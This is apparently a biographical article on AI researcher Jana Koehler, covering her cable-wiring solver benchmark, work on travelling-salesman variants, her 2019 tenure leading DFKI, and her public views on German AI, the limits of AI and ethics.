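Finding the best order is NP-hard. The proof uses preferences that contradict one another in circles, because choosing the fewest to break is a known NP-hard problem. Koehler and colleagues expect the problem to remain hard without preferences, but this is still an open question. With only one-ended cables and strict constraints, a standard sorting method finds a valid order quickly.

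#### The solver comparison

The benchmark has 278 instances. Of these, 205 come from real cable trees, mostly for cars, and industry specialists designed the other 73 to be difficult. 22 of the 278 instances have contradictory constraints, and the other 256 have a solution. The real instances involve 43 insertions on average, and the largest artificial one has 198.

Koehler and colleagues tested seven general-purpose solvers, programs that take a description of a problem and search for the best solution. Constraint solvers repeatedly rule out values that can't be part of a solution. Mixed-integer solvers work with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. OMT solvers extend programs for checking logical formulas to also minimise a given quantity. Each solver had five minutes per instance, which the team considered acceptable for the machine's operators.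 The table shows each solver's best result with default settings.

| Solver | Type | Solutions found, out of 256 | Of these, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Cplex CP | Constraint | 256 | 193 |
| Google OR-Tools | Constraint | 233 | 228 |
| Chuffed | Constraint | 229 | 144 |
| IBM Cplex MIP | Mixed-integer | 203 | 126 |
| Gurobi | Mixed-integer | 153 | 134 |
| Microsoft Z3 | OMT | 96 | 96 |
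| OptiMathSAT | OMT | 26 | 26 |

IBM's constraint solver was the only one that always found a solution, but it proved the solution optimal in only 139 cases. The table lists another 54 of its solutions as optimal because they matched the cost of a solution that another solver had proved optimal. Z3 proved none of its solutions optimal, and the team identified all 96 of its optimal solutions by the same comparison. Google's solver was better at proving optimality. On 123 instances that all three constraint solvers solved optimally, it took about five minutes in total, while IBM's took 24 and Chuffed took more than 50.

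The way the team described the problem also affected the results. IBM's constraint solver could handle the larger instances only when the description gave the order twice, first listing the hole at each position and then the position of each hole. With this double description, Google's solver found solutions to 245 instances instead of 233, but the number for IBM's mixed-integer solver fell from 203 to 138.

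The ranking may therefore partly reflect how the problem was described to each solver. The team had developed the original description for IBM's constraint solver during the industrial project and then translated it for the others. They thought the mixed-integer solvers in particular could do better with a different formulation. The comparison took about one person-year, much of it spent on these translations.

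For the largest cable trees, solutions found within five minutes weren't necessarily good. On the instance with 198 insertions, IBM's constraint solver had a solution with an objective value of 537 million after five minutes and 288 million after twenty (lower is better), but it couldn't prove that the latter was optimal. Most real cable trees are much smaller.

This work was closer to a product than an ordinary benchmark study is. The team exported the data directly from Zeta machines, and Komax technicians helped. However, the paper reports only computing times and solution costs, and doesn't report that a machine assembled any cable trees in the computed order. Neither the paper nor Hochschule Luzern's project page reports that Komax put the software into the machines it sells.

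### Travelling-salesman problems

Cable wiring is a variant of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The holes are the cities, and the cost of moving from one to the next depends on which holes the machine has already visited. Koehler and colleagues couldn't find earlier work on exactly this combination of rules and costs. Koehler later studied the wider family of problems with Sophia Saller, a co-author of the cable paper, and Andreas Karrenbauer. Their survey, which Hochschule Luzern's *AI Robotics Lab* lists as a 2023 preprint, was published in 2025.

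The survey is about approximation, which means finding a route that may not be the shortest but has a guaranteed limit on how much longer it can be. If going directly between two cities is never longer than a detour through a third, a method from the 1970s quickly finds a round trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. If the distances are arbitrary, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a round trip within any fixed percentage of the shortest unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

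Small differences in the rules can thus decide whether a guarantee is possible, and researchers have often used the same name for slightly different problems. Saller, Koehler and Karrenbauer proposed a scheme called T3CO for defining variants of the travelling salesman problem, and used it to list the best known guarantees and limits for each. For example, some variants let the salesman skip cities, and others set time windows for visits. The work is a theoretical reference and involved no solver tests or industrial partner.

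### The RoboCup team

The project Koehler currently heads in Lucerne applies optimisation to physical machines again. The student team competes in RoboCup's Smart Manufacturing League with software for optimisation and for coordinating several robots. It came third at the world championships in 2023 and 2024 and second at the German Open in 2025, according to Hochschule Luzern. All three placings came before Koehler's project began in 2026. Unlike the cable benchmark, a robot competition tests whether software works on real hardware, though under contest rules and not in a working factory.

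## Leading DFKI in 2019 and her public statements on AI

DFKI was growing quickly when Koehler took charge. Its annual financial volume rose from €14.1 million in 2006 to €48.9 million in 2018, according to figures published at the end of her term (DFKI, 2019). The German government had also just promised €3 billion for AI by 2025, and people disagreed about whether the country was falling behind. Koehler therefore had to speak publicly for German AI as well as run the centre.

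### Succession and plans for DFKI

Koehler succeeded Wahlster on 1 February 2019. He had wanted a younger generation to take over, and he stayed on as an adviser. DFKI and Saarland University marked the change with a symposium on 25 February. Koehler was scheduled to speak for half an hour about the next ten years of AI research at the centre, according to the programme sent to the press (DFKI, 2019). No text of the talk has been found, so the best source on her plans is the statement in DFKI's (2019) account of the ceremony.

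The main new feature was the "Transfer Lab", in which DFKI would work with industrial partners over a long period on fundamental breakthroughs in AI. DFKI already had living labs, where companies could see AI in use, and competence centres for particular subjects.

It is unclear whether the first of these labs already existed. Koehler describes them as a future addition in the press release, but as already under way in the translation in DFKI's March newsletter. DFKI (2025) dates one long-term collaboration, the Sartorius AI Lab, to 2019. This was probably a Transfer Lab, but the date doesn't show whether Koehler arranged it.

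The rest of her agenda was mostly economic. She said that Germany was one of the five most innovative countries in the world, and that its companies would have to innovate and adapt better to keep it there. AI could help them by recognising patterns, making decisions and optimising processes, which would save resources and make technical systems more flexible. She said people would remain the source of value creation. She wanted DFKI's research to lead to applications that "do good" and open up new markets.

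### Departure after nine months

Koehler's appointment ended by agreement with the supervisory board on 7 November 2019. Her successor, Antonio Krüger, already ran a retail research lab at DFKI. Koehler said her first months as chief executive had brought very good results but had left "clearly too little time for my scientific focus".

The board gave no separate reason. Its chairman, Hans Aukes, thanked her for excellent work and saw her decision to stay at DFKI as a sign of commitment. DFKI presented the change as an opportunity to create a more industrially oriented research department and reorganize its management. Aukes also stepped down at that meeting, after thirteen years, and Gabriël Clemens of the energy company VSE replaced him. DFKI announced this separately, and there is no evidence of a link with Koehler's departure from the leadership.

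Official announcements of this kind are usually polite whatever has happened, so a disagreement is still possible. However, no known press report gives another reason, and Koehler then stayed at DFKI as a researcher, which fits her explanation.

### Algorithmic Business and Production

The name of Koehler's new department suggests work on business processes and factories, her two main subjects in Lucerne. DFKI described the department only as "more industrially oriented", and no research programme or list of projects has been found.

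What the department produced is equally unclear. CSAuthors' bibliography doesn't link any of Koehler's papers to a department. She published the cable-wiring study and her work on travelling-salesman problems after the department began, and both would suit its name, but the cable study grew out of a Lucerne project that had ended before she returned to DFKI.

Koehler was still in Saarbrücken in September 2020, when she signed a magazine article as holder of the university's chair of AI and a scientific director at DFKI. She had therefore kept the chair after giving up the executive post, and she returned to Lucerne later.

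### Germany's position in AI

Koehler gave her most detailed defence of German AI early in her term, in an interview for *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), an issue of VDE dialog, the magazine of a German engineering association. Asked where Germany would stand in a world ranking for AI, she doubted that any single measure, such as the number of professorships or IT jobs, would reveal much, but said she was sure that Germany was in the top five overall. She offered no figures. In February she had also placed Germany in the top five, but for innovation in general.

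Koehler argued that Germany could base new products on its data from mechanical engineering and medical technology, even though the United States and China had the big online platforms and the data that came with them. She saw little sense in building a German Amazon, because no country leads in everything. Her example of German strength was Harting, which makes electrical connectors. She said connectors are less glamorous than a search engine, but no device works without them, and companies like Harting create jobs.

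Koehler thought that Germany did good research but had trouble turning ideas into products. This could take 30 or 40 years, and she thought Germans perhaps gave up too soon too often. The Americans persisted through failures. For example, the start-up behind Apple's assistant Siri came out of a long research programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. European start-ups often sold to foreign companies before they had grown.

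When the interviewers suggested that €3 billion was too little, she replied that China, with 1.3 billion people, would naturally spend more than Germany, with 80 million, and that the quality of the research mattered most. She also doubted that a single national flagship centre would help. She said that Google had begun with three or four people, and that Germany needed small teams with bold ideas, as well as good universities and vocational training across the country.

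Smaller companies often lacked the staff to develop AI themselves, so they needed partners who would share the risk. Koehler estimated that AI made up about 20 percent of the work on a typical solution and that the rest was ordinary development, without which the product would never reach a customer.

In four comments printed alongside the interview, other experts were less confident. Vera Demary and Henry Goecke of the German Economic Institute ranked Germany ninth in the world for AI start-ups, both by number and as a share of all its companies. Inessa Seifert, who had led a study of AI in industry, thought the US was ahead in machine learning and in planning and optimisation, Koehler's field. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, shared Koehler's hopes for intelligent machines and robots but thought Europe would have to spend more. Christoph Bornschein, who ran a digital agency,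 was the harshest, writing that Germany had a huge gap to close and accusing DFKI of playing it down.

Koehler's "top five" claim is hard to assess because the ranking depends on what one counts. Her case for industry has more support, since Seifert also found German companies well ahead in intelligent automation and sensors.

### The concept of AI

Koehler (2021) set out her views more fully in *Zum Begriff der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("On the concept of artificial intelligence"), written for a handbook on AI and the arts. She recalled a 1996 panel discussion in Edinburgh with John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s. As she remembered it, McCarthy rather regretted the choice. The alternative had been "complex computer applications", but the founders were young and wanted an exciting name.

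The term suggests a comparison with people, which Koehler considered unnecessary for much of the field. She took four possible aims for AI systems from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig: thinking rationally, acting rationally, thinking like a human and acting like a human. Researchers don't need to study human intelligence to pursue the first two. They can build a "rational agent", which perceives its surroundings and uses that information to choose the best available action. Koehler credited this approach with much of the progress in AI because it led researchers to rely on mathematics. Her own planners belong to the same tradition.

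She also distinguished weak AI, which may beat people at one particular task but fail at others, from strong AI, which would equal or surpass them at everything. Strong AI is now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In her view, weak AI does not need consciousness, but strong AI immediately raises the question of how intelligence and consciousness are related.

### Capabilities and limits

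In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers tried to express human knowledge as logical rules. Koehler used an example to show why this was difficult. If Max is a human and no human can fly, it follows that Max can't fly. The reasoning is correct, but if Max is a pilot, he can fly in a second sense of the word that the rule left out.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is a similar difficulty with actions. A program has to work out everything that an action leaves unchanged. When a robot carries a box, its contents normally stay inside and a nearby shelf stays where it is. But something may fall out if the robot tilts the box, and the robot may knock over the shelf if it turns abruptly. In 2021, Koehler considered the problem still unsolved. It also limits her early planners, whose guarantees hold only if the actions are described correctly.

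A weakness of machine learning is that nobody can guarantee how well a trained system will work in practice. The training data should reflect the situations the system will meet, but developers often don't know what those will be. Conditions also change over time, so developers have to monitor and retrain the system. Someone can even mislead a neural network by changing an image in ways people wouldn't notice.

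Her practical answer was to build each system for a specific task in a clearly limited environment. She had made a similar point in VDE dialog in 2019, when she asked why Amazon's Alexa speaker had no battery. Her interpretation was that a speaker that must stay plugged in also stays in controlled conditions, but she cited nothing from Amazon to support this.

She also warned against assuming that success in one field would carry over to another. IBM's Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it did not bring the breakthrough in medical diagnosis and treatment that people had expected.

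AI has since passed some of the limits she described. In 2019 she said that machines were still very far from really understanding language, and in 2021 that voice assistants couldn't yet hold complex conversations in which the context changed. Chatbots now hold such conversations routinely, and one model can work in many fields. People still disagree about whether these models really understand language.

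Koehler ended her 2021 survey with four fundamental problems that she thought AI research still had to solve. She called them "the four big As", from their German names:

- **Abstraction:** People move easily between levels of detail. The knowledge in a neural network consists of up to millions of nodes and connections, and nobody could yet translate it into terms that people understand.
- **Analogy:** People see links between things that seem unrelated, which is part of their creativity.
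- **Argumentation:** An intelligent system should be able to justify its decisions, consider other people's arguments and change its view if necessary.
- **Everyday knowledge (*Alltagswissen*):** To be useful in daily life, a system must learn how the physical world and society work, and also be able to forget.

Analogy now looks like much less of a barrier for AI. AI systems have proved new mathematical results, which probably requires some ability to connect distant ideas.

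Abstraction, in Koehler's sense of making a network's decisions understandable, is still a serious problem. Researchers can identify some concepts inside a large network but can't yet fully explain how it reaches a decision.

### Choosing AI projects

The September 2020 article gave managers practical advice. Koehler (2020) wrote it for *Handelsblatt Journal*, in a special publication by Euroforum. Designers commonly ask whether a new product is technically feasible, whether users want it, and whether it can survive in the market. Koehler thought these questions were too narrow for AI. In her experience, AI projects failed almost more often because managers had overlooked whether the technology would last or whether the business really wanted the result than because the technology didn't work. She gave no statistics for this.

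Her solution was to ask each question from three points of view, which gives nine questions in all:

| | Technology | Market | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Viable?** | Will the technology last, or is it mostly hype? | Can the product make a profit in the medium term and be developed further? | How must the organisation and its culture change? |
| **Desirable?** | Can the company keep the risks at an acceptable level? | Does the new business model suit the company, even with new competitors? | Will customers and staff accept it, and what ethical issues does it raise? |
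| **Feasible?** | Will it work reliably with the company's real data and systems? | Is there enough money for data, integration and risk management? | Are the necessary skills and partners available? |

Koehler thought that if a company wanted to use deep learning to send each customer enquiry to the most suitable adviser, its staff would matter more than its choice of software, even though developers might spend much of their time on that choice. The system can learn only if staff carefully record enquiries and answers. The savings must also cover monitoring and further development, which are needed because the system learns from the past and has to make reliable predictions about the future.

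Prototypes can mislead for a similar reason. A team can prepare the data for a prototype by hand, but a finished product that needs the same manual work may be impossible. Koehler therefore advised managers to keep asking the questions throughout a project and to decide at fixed points whether to continue, change course or stop.

Koehler saw risk as inherent in current AI methods because they work with probabilities. How much this matters depends on the use, since a poor recommendation in an online shop is far less serious than a wrong medical diagnosis. She also noted that some initially popular products lost favour when customers realised they were being watched or manipulated.

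### Goals, responsibility and the human role

In the 2019 interview, Koehler defined intelligence as the ability to set goals and develop behaviour that achieves them. People can do both. If computers could too, she said, we would have to decide whether to let them choose their own goals, whether those goals were compatible with ours, and what behaviour to allow. She said people should set the goals for machines and control their behaviour.

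She considered it exaggerated and dangerous to believe that a single AI would solve all our problems. In her view, people had to solve them with the help of many technologies. She also opposed using AI to replace workers, and thought companies should move them to more interesting work instead. Her reason, as in February, was that people are the source of value creation.

In the 2021 chapter, Koehler offered more questions than rules. She thought it ethically justified to require that people can always recognise a talking machine as a machine. She criticised voice assistants with female voices that stay friendly and submissive in every situation, because they affect how people see women. She pointed out that a human driver acts largely without thinking in an emergency, while a self-driving car calculates what to do, so someone has to consider in advance whom the car should protect. She left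 open whether an AI system could be liable for its mistakes.

She came closest to discussing extreme risk when she talked about films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a machine with its own goals turns against people. She didn't say how likely she thought this was or predict when AGI would arrive. She cited researchers who considered AGI very distant, as well as Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans and machines to merge in about 2045. She thought a machine equal to humans would force us to reconsider our attitude to such machines and their rights. She wanted AI to help us live a good life, a goal she called simple to state and hard to achieve.

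The chapter is the latest known statement of her general views. A brief search found no statements by her from 2022 or later on language models, the EU's AI Act or extreme risk, but she may well have discussed these subjects in talks or interviews.
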